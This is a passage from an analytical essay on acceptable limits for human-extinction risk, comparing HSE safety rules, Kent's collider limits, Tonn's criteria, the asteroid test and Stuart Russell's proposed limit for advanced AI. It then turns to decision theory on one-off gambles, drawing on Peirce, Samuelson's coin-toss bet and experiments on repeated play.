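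HSE became less sure that large accidents deserve extra weight. In its guidance, HSE cited research that questioned the practice, and it told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. By that measure, a slope of −1 is easier to defend than a slope of −2, unless extinction involves some loss beyond 8 billion deaths.

### ALARP and extinction

Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. When a hazard threatens everyone, even a tiny reduction is worth a lot. Cutting an extinction risk by 1 in 100 million a year would save an expected 80 lives a year. HSE put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the reduction would be worth about £132 million a year.

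If gross disproportion is set at ten times the benefit, the highest multiple suggested, a company might have to spend up to £1.3 billion a year to reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸. The sum looks less extravagant when divided among the people it protects, at about 17 pence each a year.

The duty also continues long after the risk has become very small. Eliminating a remaining extinction risk of 10⁻¹² per year would be worth about £13,000 a year, which could still justify a simple precaution. At 10⁻¹⁵ per year, the benefit would be about £13. The duty would therefore end at roughly this level, which is a billion times below the individual risk that HSE normally regards as insignificant.

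These sums are rough, because a British value for preventing a death would be too high for many poorer countries. They also leave out future generations and the value people place on humanity continuing, because HSE's figure reflects only what people would pay to make themselves slightly safer.

For ordinary hazards, companies can often avoid such calculations by following recognised good practice. Nobody has established good practice for a technology that could end humanity, and it can't be learned from previous extinctions. When a hazard has no good practice of its own, HSE tells its staff to look for good practice in comparable circumstances, but they may use it only if it can be transferred or suitably modified.

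Developers of advanced AI have not settled on a common approach to acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power with the methods of companies building the most capable AI systems. These companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of stating how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. Many also consider only the risk a new system adds to a baseline, and their baselines differ. Copying competitors would therefore not show that a company's extinction risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

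HSE's framework makes some allowance for such dangers. HSE calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or could affect future generations. If the benefits cannot justify the risk, regulators should consider a ban. HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", but it doesn't say which ones.

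### Kent's limits for physics experiments

Several writers have proposed risk limits specifically for extinction. A CERN team had used astronomical observations to bound the risk from the RHIC collider at 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, proposed a limit in response.

Kent multiplied the bound on the chance that the collider would kill everyone, 2 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million), by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that rational people are usually averse to risk, so a chance of this size is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. It follows that the bound is not low enough by itself to justify the experiment.

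Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But individual risk is the wrong measure here, for the reason given at the start of this discussion, even though most people ignore a 1 in 50 million risk to themselves. Kent compares that risk to an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year.

The comparison with certain deaths is less decisive than Kent suggests. Governments approve projects that they can expect to kill people. According to HSE, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work in 1999–2000. At that rate, a project that employed 21,000 builders for a year would lead to about one death on average. But builders are paid and have some choice about doing the work, whereas Kent's example concerns the general public, who would get little from a physics experiment apart from knowledge.

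Kent considered an extinction risk negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one. With 6 billion people, the risk from the whole experiment would have to be far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A second group of physicists, who reviewed the collider's safety for its operators, had calculated several bounds on the risk, the lowest of which was 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Even at that bound, the expected number of deaths is 0.12, which Kent compared to a 1 in 8 chance of killing one person.

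Kent then derived a much stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The radiation protection board wanted operators to keep improving a waste site until the yearly risk to the people most exposed to it was below 1 in a million. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent assumed five, so the expected number of deaths at the board's target is 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. An extinction risk with the same expected toll would be

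5 × 10⁻⁶ / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Kent argued that the acceptable risk should be far below even this figure, because people are averse to large losses.

The limit for extinction depends heavily on which policy Kent chose to extend, because British authorities were much stricter with nuclear waste than with chemical plants. The board's absolute ceiling for waste sites was 1 in 100,000 a year, which would have given a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴. HSE's criterion for industrial sites allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 50 people, which leads to a limit of about 10⁻¹².

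So far, Kent had counted only people alive today. To include future generations, Kent assumed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a hundred years. The total is then

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

This number of future lives is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit becomes 10 million times stricter, at 10⁻²² per year. The calculation leaves out settlement of other planets, which could make the number larger.

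Kent sees no reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown descendant. The radiation protection board likewise required that future people receive at least as much protection as people today. But the board was protecting people who would exist and might fall ill, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing, and Kent admits that it is unclear who would suffer this loss. He also concedes that anyone who does not think killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone has no reason to accept the stricter limit.

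The limit also depends on the assumption that humanity will survive for a billion years, which requires the very low long-term risk that Thorstad calculated. If the risk remained at 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity could expect to survive for about 100,000 more years. The number of future lives would fall to about 10¹³, and Kent's reasoning would give a limit of about 10⁻¹⁸ per year, ten thousand times higher than 10⁻²².

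### Tonn's obligations to future generations

Bruce Tonn, an American futurist, started from obligations to future generations instead of existing safety rules. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) quantified three of these obligations as the Fairness Criterion, the Unfinished Business Criterion and the Maintaining Options Criterion. All three lead to an acceptable extinction risk of 10⁻²⁰ or less.

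Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, later described the duty to maintain options as leaving future generations able to explore paths of their own. Human extinction is an irreversible loss that would take away all of their choices, whereas burning all the oil would take away only some.

The agreement between the three criteria is weaker support for 10⁻²⁰ than it may seem. They all express duties to the same future people, so anyone who doubts that such duties can be converted into a probability will find none of them convincing. A person could accept all these duties and still think that keeping the risk to 10⁻¹⁵ fulfils them.

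Tonn's limit also covers more dangers than Kent's, because it applies to the total risk of extinction rather than the risk added by one experiment. That total would include natural disasters and slow causes such as declining birth rates, which Tonn and Tonn discuss as a possible route to extinction. A regulator could not keep that total below 10⁻²⁰ by refusing to permit dangerous projects.

The risk to humanity almost certainly exceeds such a limit already. Kent puts the risk of extinction by asteroid at roughly 10⁻⁹ per year, which is 100 billion times the limit. This is hard to reconcile with a claim in Tonn's *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* that humanity meets the ethical standard for its own extinction, although "by chance, not by design".

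Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, examined what societies should do when the risk is too high. They described six levels of action, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which whole economies are organised around preventing extinction. A limit that humanity always exceeds cannot by itself determine which level is appropriate, so they also considered how high the risk might be, how uncertain the estimates are and which obligations people accept.

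### The asteroid test

Some of those who shaped policy at CERN and at Brookhaven, the laboratory that runs RHIC, discussed a more lenient rule called the "asteroid test". It allows people to create a new extinction risk if it is smaller than the existing risk from asteroids. A ten-kilometre asteroid has a 10⁻⁸ chance per year of hitting Earth but might not kill everyone, so Kent puts the extinction risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year and the test's limit at about 10⁻⁹ per year. A stricter version requires the new risk to be very small compared with the asteroid risk.

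The test appeals to many people because the asteroid risk is familiar and hardly anyone worries about it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned similarly when it limited the risk from reactors to 0.1% of the risks that people living nearby already faced. If a new technology were allowed to add at most 0.1% to the asteroid risk, the limit would be 10⁻¹² per year, close to the limit from HSE's criterion at a slope of −1.

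Kent objects that one danger does not justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Everyone alive today will very probably be dead within 120 years, mostly from natural causes. But an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that these deaths were barely noticeable among all the others.

The test also assumes that nothing can be done about asteroids, or that their risk is small enough to tolerate. Kent points out that scientists were already seriously considering countermeasures. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, though an asteroid ten kilometres across would be far harder to move. If better defences made asteroids less dangerous, the test would become stricter for every laboratory, even though the experiments had not changed.

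The two estimates of the asteroid risk that Stern compared would give very different yearly limits, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸. The test also applies to only one new risk at a time. A thousand technologies that each just passed it at 10⁻⁹ would together create a risk of about 1 in a million a year, which brings back the original problem with individual limits.

### Russell's limit for advanced AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has argued for a similar limit on extinction risk from advanced AI. In testimony on 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he said that the risk should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he thought humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

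Russell has also reached this figure in another way. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him as starting from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million per year. Since extinction would be much worse, Russell suggested a limit between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

The meltdown risk used as the starting point for Russell's argument is uncertain. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the argument with a risk of 1 in a million per year, ten times higher than a starting point of 1 in 10 million. The American target for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, though such damage does not always release much radiation.

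The step from meltdowns to extinction is more questionable, because Russell makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter for extinction. Suppose a meltdown killed 1,000 people on average. Extinction would kill 8 million times as many, so keeping expected deaths the same would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴ per year. At Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸, the expected toll is 80 deaths a year, or 800 over ten years, which is several times the 120 deaths that Kent considered unacceptable for the collider. Russell's limit would be very demanding for AI companies, but it is one of the most lenient anyone has suggested for extinction.

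Russell would require developers to prove that they meet the limit before they release a system. Asked whether there was a reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, Russell said this was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. A developer could therefore fail Russell's test now simply because it has no way to show that its system is safe enough.

### Comparing the limits

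The proposals differ by a factor of 100 trillion, even without the individual limit. The last column assumes a population of 8 billion and leaves out future generations.

| Proposal | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Unit of exposure | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" individual risk, applied to everyone | 10⁻⁶ | year | 8,000 |
| Russell | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | year | 80 to 8 |
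| Asteroid test | about 10⁻⁹ | year | 8 |
| Kent, fewer than one expected death | far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | whole experiment | far below 1.3 |
| HSE's criterion extended at slope −1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | year | 0.01 |
| Kent, people alive today | far below 10⁻¹⁵ | year | far below 0.00001 |
| Tonn | 10⁻²⁰ or less | none given with the figure | less than 10⁻¹⁰ |
| HSE's criterion extended at slope −2 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | year | about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
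| Kent, including future lives | far below 10⁻²² | year | far below 10⁻¹² |

Tonn's summary gives the limit as a probability of 10⁻²⁰ without specifying a time period, but Tonn and Stiefel assess extinction risks over 1,000 years. If the limit also applies to 1,000 years, it amounts to 10⁻²³ per year and is the strictest in the table.

Most of these limits are yearly, but the estimates people compare with them often cover an entire event. Spread evenly over the collider's ten-year run, the CERN bound comes to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. This is 2 million times Kent's limit for people alive today and twice the limit in the asteroid test.

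The same problem affects Russell's claim that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Whitworth reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Google's head, Sundar Pichai, puts it at 10%. These estimates have no stated period, and catastrophic harm need not mean extinction. Dividing 10% by Russell's yearly limits gives a factor of 10 million to 100 million. Russell's smaller factor would be right if the 10% were spread over a century, at about 0.1% a year.

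A 10% chance of extinction from AI would exceed Russell's limit even if it were spread over a million years. The choice of period still affects how a yearly limit should apply to a single decision. If most of the danger comes when developers first switch on a superintelligent system, almost all of the 10% falls in that year. If the danger continues for as long as such systems exist, a yearly limit makes more sense, but the total risk keeps growing. Russell compares this to boarding a plane that takes off and never lands, so that it "has to work perfectly for ever".

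### The missing benefits

A common objection to all these limits is that they ignore what people would gain by accepting the danger. Kent thinks this is partly fair. The argument about 120 deaths already accounts for the benefits, because people who would reject a collider certain to kill 120 members of the public know they would be giving up its discoveries. This defence does not apply to the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and Kent accepts that a cost-benefit analysis might show that limit to be too strict. Kent adds that the collider's supporters should then argue that its benefits justify the risk, instead of calling the risk negligible.

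Benefits can change how much risk people will accept. During the Second World War, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million. Few people would accept the same risk for a physics experiment in peacetime.

Others told Kent that such strict limits would stop many human activities besides colliders. Kent replied that nobody had shown which activities, and that scientists had made little effort to reduce the risk bounds for RHIC. He argued that they could have done more theoretical work and approached full power in careful stages, and that they should be willing to postpone or abandon an experiment that still could not meet the limit.

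Kent's reply doesn't cover technologies that protect people from other dangers. HSE observes that electricity carries a risk of death of around 1 in a million a year but saves many more lives by providing light, heat and power for medical equipment. Similarly, a technology that carries some risk of extinction could lower the total risk. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids cut the annual chance of extinction by impact from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, but had a 10⁻¹² annual chance of causing extinction through a malfunction. If asteroids were the only other danger, the system would cut humanity's total extinction risk by almost 90%, yet a fixed limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would forbid it.

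## Should a gamble taken once be judged like the same gamble taken many times?

Many of the proposed limits on extinction risk depend on expected deaths, which are an average of the possible death tolls weighted by their probabilities. Over millions of flights, airline regulators can watch the actual number of deaths settle near this average. When people take a gamble only once, they have no series of results to average. Kent calculated 120 expected deaths from the RHIC collider, but the only possible outcomes were no deaths or 6 billion. It isn't obvious that an average should guide a choice when it cannot be the result.

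### Peirce's two packs of cards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce posed the problem in 1878. A man must choose one of two packs and draw a single card from it. The first pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the second has 25 black cards and one red card. If he draws red, he gets eternal happiness, and if he draws black, eternal misery. Anyone would choose the first pack, which gives a 25 in 26 chance of happiness, or about 96%.

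Peirce found it hard to say why. He took a probability to be a frequency, the share of cases in a long series in which something happens, so "25 in 26" describes what would happen over thousands of draws from the first pack. But the man will draw only once. If he chose the first pack and drew the black card, it would be no comfort that most other draws would have been red. *The short run* (*Philosophy of Science*, 1955) explains that without an answer to this puzzle, nobody can say why people should use probabilities in practical decisions.

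The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, retells the story with packs of 25 cards, in which a single marked card decides the man's fate, so the better pack gives him a 24 in 25 chance of felicity. Putnam argues that the obvious reasons for choosing that pack are circular. Saying that the man will probably get felicity from it assumes that a person who acts only once should care about what is probable, which is the very point in question. Adding that a reasonable person expects what is probable doesn't help if "probable" just means what it is reasonable to expect.

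Peirce answered that the man must care about more than his own fate. A lifetime contains a limited number of risks, so nobody can be sure that their own results will match the probabilities. A community of reasoning beings that lasts indefinitely faces an unlimited number of risks. If all its members choose the better pack whenever they face this choice, about 25 in 26 of them will be happy. A man who identifies with this community therefore has a reason to choose the better pack, and Peirce concluded that logic requires people not to be selfish.

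About a generation later, in *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, Peirce kept this social principle but withdrew his definition of probability as a ratio of actual occurrences. Someone could throw a die once and then dissolve it in nitric acid, yet the die would still have had a probability of landing on six. So he redefined probability as the ratio that would occur in an endless series of throws. This explains what a probability can mean for a die thrown once, but not why the man with the two packs should act on the probability.

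Putnam finds Peirce's answer incredible. A man who faces everlasting woe chooses the better pack to save himself, and the welfare of other people who draw cards has little to do with it. If the long run were the only reason to follow probabilities, old people would have less reason to be reasonable as they ran out of choices. Putnam borrows Wittgenstein's line "This is where my spade is turned" to say that people ought to act on the probabilities, even once, and that nothing more basic explains this obligation.

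Peirce's answer is even harder to apply when the whole community is at stake. If humanity draws the black card, no larger group remains to draw the red ones, unless beings on other planets count. Peirce did count any beings that humans might come into contact with, and he admitted that people could only hope that their community would last indefinitely. A better argument for using probabilities in decisions about extinction would not rely on a long run.

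### Expected utility without a long run

One common argument for maximising expected utility relies on the law of large numbers and has the same weakness as Peirce's answer. Under this law, the average result of many independent repetitions of a gamble is very likely to be close to the gamble's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives three objections. First, people make some of their most important decisions, such as whom to marry, only a few times. Second, the results of repeated choices can depend on each other. A failed course of antibiotics, for example, can spread resistant bacteria through a patient's body, making the next course more likely to fail. Third, the law makes it only highly probable that the average will be close, so anyone who relies on it must already accept that high probabilities are a good guide.

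In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a justification that does not depend on the gamble being repeated. They started from axioms, conditions that a rational person's preferences should satisfy. A common modern version has four axioms.

The first axiom, completeness, requires a person faced with any two options to prefer one or be indifferent between them. The second, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The third, continuity, requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good for that person as B. The fourth, independence, requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble with a 10% chance of A to one with a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is identical. The same holds for any other percentage.

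Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Their method also measures the utilities. Suppose a worker's best outcome is a new job, with a utility of 1, and the worst is unemployment, with a utility of 0. If the worker is indifferent between keeping the present job and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the new job and a 30% chance of unemployment, the present job has a utility of 0.7. If the chance of the new job rises to 80%, the worker should accept the gamble. This reasoning applies to a single gamble, even if the worker never gambles again.

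The axioms also settle Peirce's puzzle. With either pack, one of the 26 chances leads to felicity and another to woe. The other 24 lead to felicity with the first pack and woe with the second. By independence, anyone who prefers felicity to woe must choose the first pack. However, a sceptic could reply that independence already assumes that a bigger chance of a better prize is worth having. The axioms therefore don't remove the need for Putnam's basic obligation, but they do show what else follows once a person accepts something like it.

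Putnam also has doubts about the axioms, mainly about comparing very different things. Suppose a woman is torn between a religious life of self-denial and a life of pleasure. She prefers a life of pleasure with a loving partner to one with a cold partner, but she has no preference between the religious life and either of these. The axioms treat having no preference as indifference, so the religious life must rank equally with both lives of pleasure. The two lives of pleasure must then rank equally with each other, but she prefers the one with the loving partner.

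Decision theorists have an argument for ruling out such preferences. If the woman wouldn't mind swapping the better life of pleasure for the religious life, and then the religious life for the worse life of pleasure, someone could make her worse off in two steps without her complaining. Putnam replies that she would complain, because she wants to choose her way of life herself. This is a good reason to object to swaps another person makes for her, but it is less clear how it helps if she makes both swaps herself.

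If some outcomes are incomparable, expected utility cannot rank every gamble. A person might be unable to say whether curing many diseases would compensate for a slightly higher chance of human extinction, and yet not think that the two exactly balance. No formula can give this person an answer until they decide how much each outcome matters to them.

Another difficulty is that some risks have no record from which to estimate probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as given, as they are with a pack of cards. The American statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, which would suit dangers that nobody has observed. But his proof requires that for every outcome, some act would produce it whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find this implausible, since there would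 have to be an act that brings total bliss for everyone even if a meteor wipes out the human race.

### Samuelson's colleague

The axioms let people judge one gamble and a hundred by the same rule, but they don't settle whether someone may refuse the one and accept the hundred. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss at lunch. They would win $200 if they called the toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One "distinguished scholar" refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets.

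Many people find it sensible to refuse one such bet but accept 100 of them. A single bet has an expected gain of $50 and a 50% chance of losing $100. According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. The worst possible result, losing all 100 bets, is a loss of $10,000. The chance of losing even $1,000 is about 1 in 25,000.

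Samuelson nevertheless called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy. He proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they must also refuse the series. Stefánsson gives a careful version of the proof, which starts from the last bet and works backwards.

After 99 bets, the colleague could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer than when he started. By assumption, he would refuse a single bet at every point in this range, so he would refuse the hundredth bet whatever the earlier results. He therefore prefers a package of 99 bets to a package of 100. In the package of 99, the ninety-ninth bet is the last, and he would refuse it for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet, so by transitivity he prefers no bets to 100 bets.

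A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the badness of the colleague's financial position is 1 at the start, doubles with every $100 he loses and halves with every $100 he gains. Winning the bet would reduce it to ¼ and losing would raise it to 2, so the expected badness after one bet is

½ × ¼ + ½ × 2 = 1.125

This is worse than 1, so he refuses. After any number of wins or losses, all these figures change by the same factor, so he would refuse again. Each further bet multiplies the expected badness by 1.125. It is about 1.27 after two bets and about 130,000 after 100, because the rare large losses are so bad.

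But this person would also refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning a billion dollars. Losing contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected badness, so no prize could bring the total below 1. Even if his attitude were milder, and only just made him refuse the original bet at every level of wealth, he would still refuse any coin toss that might lose him $145. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that refusing small favourable bets at every level of wealth commits a person to refusing large bets that almost anyone would take.

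Samuelson's proof is valid, but few people are likely to satisfy its premise. Suppose instead that the colleague counts every dollar below his present wealth as 2.5 times as important as a dollar above it. One bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to him, so he refuses. Two bets give a ¼ chance of winning $400, a ½ chance of winning $100 and a ¼ chance of losing $200, so they are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25

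He should accept the two bets, which is consistent with expected utility theory because he would accept a single bet if he were already $100 richer. Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes and the harm from losses did not become infinite at lower ones.

### How economists and philosophers replied

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, concluded that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, explains that Ross's result requires a limit on how much utility a person can lose, but no limit on how much they can gain. These conditions may suit many financial bets, but they are harder to defend for a gamble with humanity's survival, where some people believe the possible loss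 far outweighs any gain.

Whelan defends Samuelson's conclusion without relying on his premise. Economists usually assume that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. Under that assumption, Whelan shows that the minimum wealth a person needs to accept a package of small bets rises with the number of bets. For larger bets, he calculates this minimum directly, using a standard utility function. With one typical setting of that function, a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $420 would accept one bet but refuse two, which is the opposite of what the colleague wanted.

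Whelan left out packages of bets that could cost people more than they owned, so only someone with more than $10,000 could take 100 bets. A person with $10,001 would refuse the single bet only if their risk aversion was above 48 on the scale Whelan uses, and would accept the 100 bets only if it was below about 8.5. The colleague's risk aversion could not have met both conditions. Since studies of real behaviour find values well below 8.5, Whelan thinks it is odder that the colleague refused one bet than that he wanted a hundred.

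Whelan also disputes Samuelson's approach of considering the bets one at a time, because a person who would accept one bet alone may refuse to add it to several others. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because the proof assumes that the person refuses the bet at every relevant level of wealth, so the results of earlier bets don't matter. Whelan's examples do show that the reasoning can't be reversed, since someone who accepts a single bet at their present wealth may still refuse a series.

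The colleague might have wanted the freedom to stop after a few losses. Whelan cites the economist Christian Gollier, who found in 1996 that this option can make people accept bets they would refuse if offered alone. Samuelson ruled it out by holding his colleague to the full 100 tosses. The chance to stop is often valuable in real repeated activities, as it was when regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

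Stefánsson instead questions the theory behind the proof. The proof relies on a principle called Event-Wise Dominance. Roughly, if you would prefer one option to another whichever of several events happened, you should prefer it before you know which one happens. In the colleague's case, the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses. He would refuse the last bet after any of them, so by this principle he should refuse it in advance.

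Stefánsson compares this with a lottery of 100 tickets. Option A pays $3,500 if the winning ticket is between 2 and 34, and option B pays $2,400 if it is between 1 and 34. A cautious person might prefer A, because a 33% chance of $3,500 looks better than a 34% chance of $2,400. But if they learned that the winning ticket was between 1 and 34, they might prefer B, which would then pay $2,400 for certain. If so, Event-Wise Dominance requires them to choose B from the start, because both options pay nothing if the ticket is above 34.

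Stefánsson thinks the cautious person can reasonably choose A. A pays more on tickets 2 to 34, which is a reason to choose it. Similarly, the hundredth coin toss would make the colleague richer half the time, whatever happened in the first 99. Someone who rejects Event-Wise Dominance can rationally refuse one bet and accept 100.

This freedom creates a problem if somebody offers the colleague the same bets one at a time. He would refuse the last one. Knowing this, he would refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. He would end up with no bets, even though he would gladly have taken all 100 together. He could avoid this by sticking to a plan, but he would then have to accept the last bet against his own preference at the time.

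### Seeing each gamble as part of a lifetime

Everyone takes many different risks over a lifetime, though hardly anyone is offered the same bet 100 times. Some philosophers have argued that people should judge each risk as part of this lifelong series. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma, 2019) applies the idea to risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Thoma argues that if people follow plans for their whole lives, the theory's recommendations are almost the same as those of ordinary expected utility.

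Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* illustrates such arguments with two ways of spending $50 on charity. The first cures one person of blindness for certain. The second has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people and otherwise cures nobody, so it cures slightly more people in expectation (1.01). Suppose a cautious donor measures the utility of curing *v* people as the natural logarithm of *v* + 1. For a single donation, the safe option has a utility of about 0.69 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.05. If the donor makes the same choice 10,000 times, always choosing the safe option has a utility of about 9.21 and always choosing the gamble has an expected utility of about 9.22. The donor should therefore choose the safe option for a single donation but the gamble for 10,000 donations.

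Wilkinson does not think such examples make caution pointless. The long-run argument has several exceptions, including choices with very high stakes and choices people make near the end of their lives. In both cases, later decisions can't make up for a bad result. Risking extinction involves higher stakes than almost any other choice, and losing would prevent any later decisions. A cautious person therefore can't assume that humanity's other gambles will offset a loss in this one.

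### How people choose in experiments

*Investment Decisions and Time Horizon* reports an experiment in which business students valued simple gambles that they would play once, 5 times or 50 times. The students understood that total winnings would vary more with more plays, but they showed Samuelson's fallacy. Their judgments of risk had little to do with this variation and depended more on the chance of losing money, which they overestimated.

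DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, review many earlier experiments in which people chose the option with the higher expected value more often when they would play it repeatedly. They then examined a pattern of choices that no expected-utility maximiser could make. Participants chose between two options in each of these problems:

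| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $60 for certain | 80% chance of $100 |
| Scaled down | 25% chance of $60 | 20% chance of $100 |

The second problem is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Many people take the certain $60 in the first problem and the 20% chance of $100 in the second. If u is utility and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that u($60) is more than 0.8 × u($100). The second implies that 0.25 × u($60) is less than 0.2 × u($100), so u($60) is less than 0.8 × u($100). These inequalities can't both be true. Psychologists call this pattern of choices a common-ratio effect.

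Several earlier experiments had found that the effect disappeared when people chose for repeated play. In seven studies, DeKay and colleagues randomly assigned 2,391 participants to gambles that would run once, 10 times or 100 times. Participants had to make one choice for the whole series. The researchers also tested a second pair of problems with very small chances of winning. In one study they paid participants according to their choices, and in others they checked that people had noticed how many times the gamble would run.

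Repeated play weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. In the six studies where each participant answered both problems, 56% made the inconsistent pair of choices shown above when the gamble ran once, and 48% did when it ran 10 or 100 times. For the problems with very small chances, the share fell from 61% to 47%. A clear effect remained in repeated play when the researchers combined their results with those of earlier experiments.

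Some participants gave up a very good deal. Over 100 plays, the certain option in the original problem pays $6,000, while the riskier one pays $8,000 on average and has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of paying below $6,000. Neither prompts to think about the long run nor being good with numbers reliably helped. Most of the payoffs were imaginary and all were small, so the studies can't show how people would treat a gamble with their lives. But they suggest that people often don't use the average as a guide even when they are almost sure to get something close to it.

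### Dividing a risk and adding more risks

Samuelson thought his colleague had confused taking on more risks with sharing them. Insurance protects people mainly by dividing each risk among many owners, so that no single shipwreck ruins anyone. If an insurance company doubles the number of ships it insures but keeps the same owners, it also doubles the most it could lose, although people commonly say that insuring more ships makes it safer.

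The colleague could have done the same by asking for 100 smaller bets, each with $2 to win and $1 to lose:

| Offer | Expected gain | Typical variation (standard deviation) | Chance of losing money | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $100 against $200 | $50 | $150 | 1 in 2 | −$100 |
| 100 bets of $100 against $200 | $5,000 | $1,500 | about 1 in 2,300 | −$10,000 |
| 100 bets of $1 against $2 | $50 | $15 | about 1 in 2,300 | −$100 |

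The second and third offers have the same chance of a loss, but adding bets makes the variation ten times that of a single bet, while dividing the bet makes it one-tenth as large. According to Samuelson, any expected-utility maximiser would accept a favourable bet if it were divided finely enough, because utility is almost linear over very small changes in wealth.

Suppose 100 merchants each own a ship worth $1 million, and each ship has an independent 1% chance of sinking. Each merchant has a 1% chance of losing everything and an expected loss of $10,000. If every merchant instead owns a hundredth of every ship, the expected loss is the same, but the chance that a merchant loses more than 5% of the investment falls to about 1 in 1,900. Pooling reduces the risk because the ships sink independently and the merchants share the losses. If a single hurricane sank all 100 ships, every merchant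 would still lose everything.

Extinction resembles the hurricane. Eight billion people can't divide the loss into small pieces, because each of them would lose their whole life. Nobody would be left to pay compensation, as insurers in other countries can after an earthquake. A smaller experiment might make a disaster less likely, but wouldn't make it any less severe. If humanity lived on 100 separate planets and each ran its own risky experiment, the danger would be divided in the way Samuelson meant, but on one planet each new experiment adds another risk.

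Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), a response to the economist Tyler Cowen's case for pursuing long-term growth, describes a gamble with a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilization. The expected result is a 50% increase in wealth, but according to the essay, Cowen would probably reject the gamble as unethical. It has the same odds and the same ratio of gain to loss as the bet Samuelson offered at lunch, with a gain of 200% against a loss of 100%. The gamble can't be split into smaller ones, because it puts all of civilization at stake at once. If it could be split into 100 independent bets, each either adding 2% to the world's wealth or taking away 1%, the expected gain would still be 50%, but the chance of ending up poorer would be only 1 in 2,300.

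## What changes when one loss ends the series?

Samuelson's colleague could lose any of his 100 bets and still play the next one. Repetition made the series attractive because later wins could make up for earlier losses. No later win can make up for a loss that ends the series. The more often someone takes such a gamble, the more likely they are to lose everything, even if the odds favour them each time.

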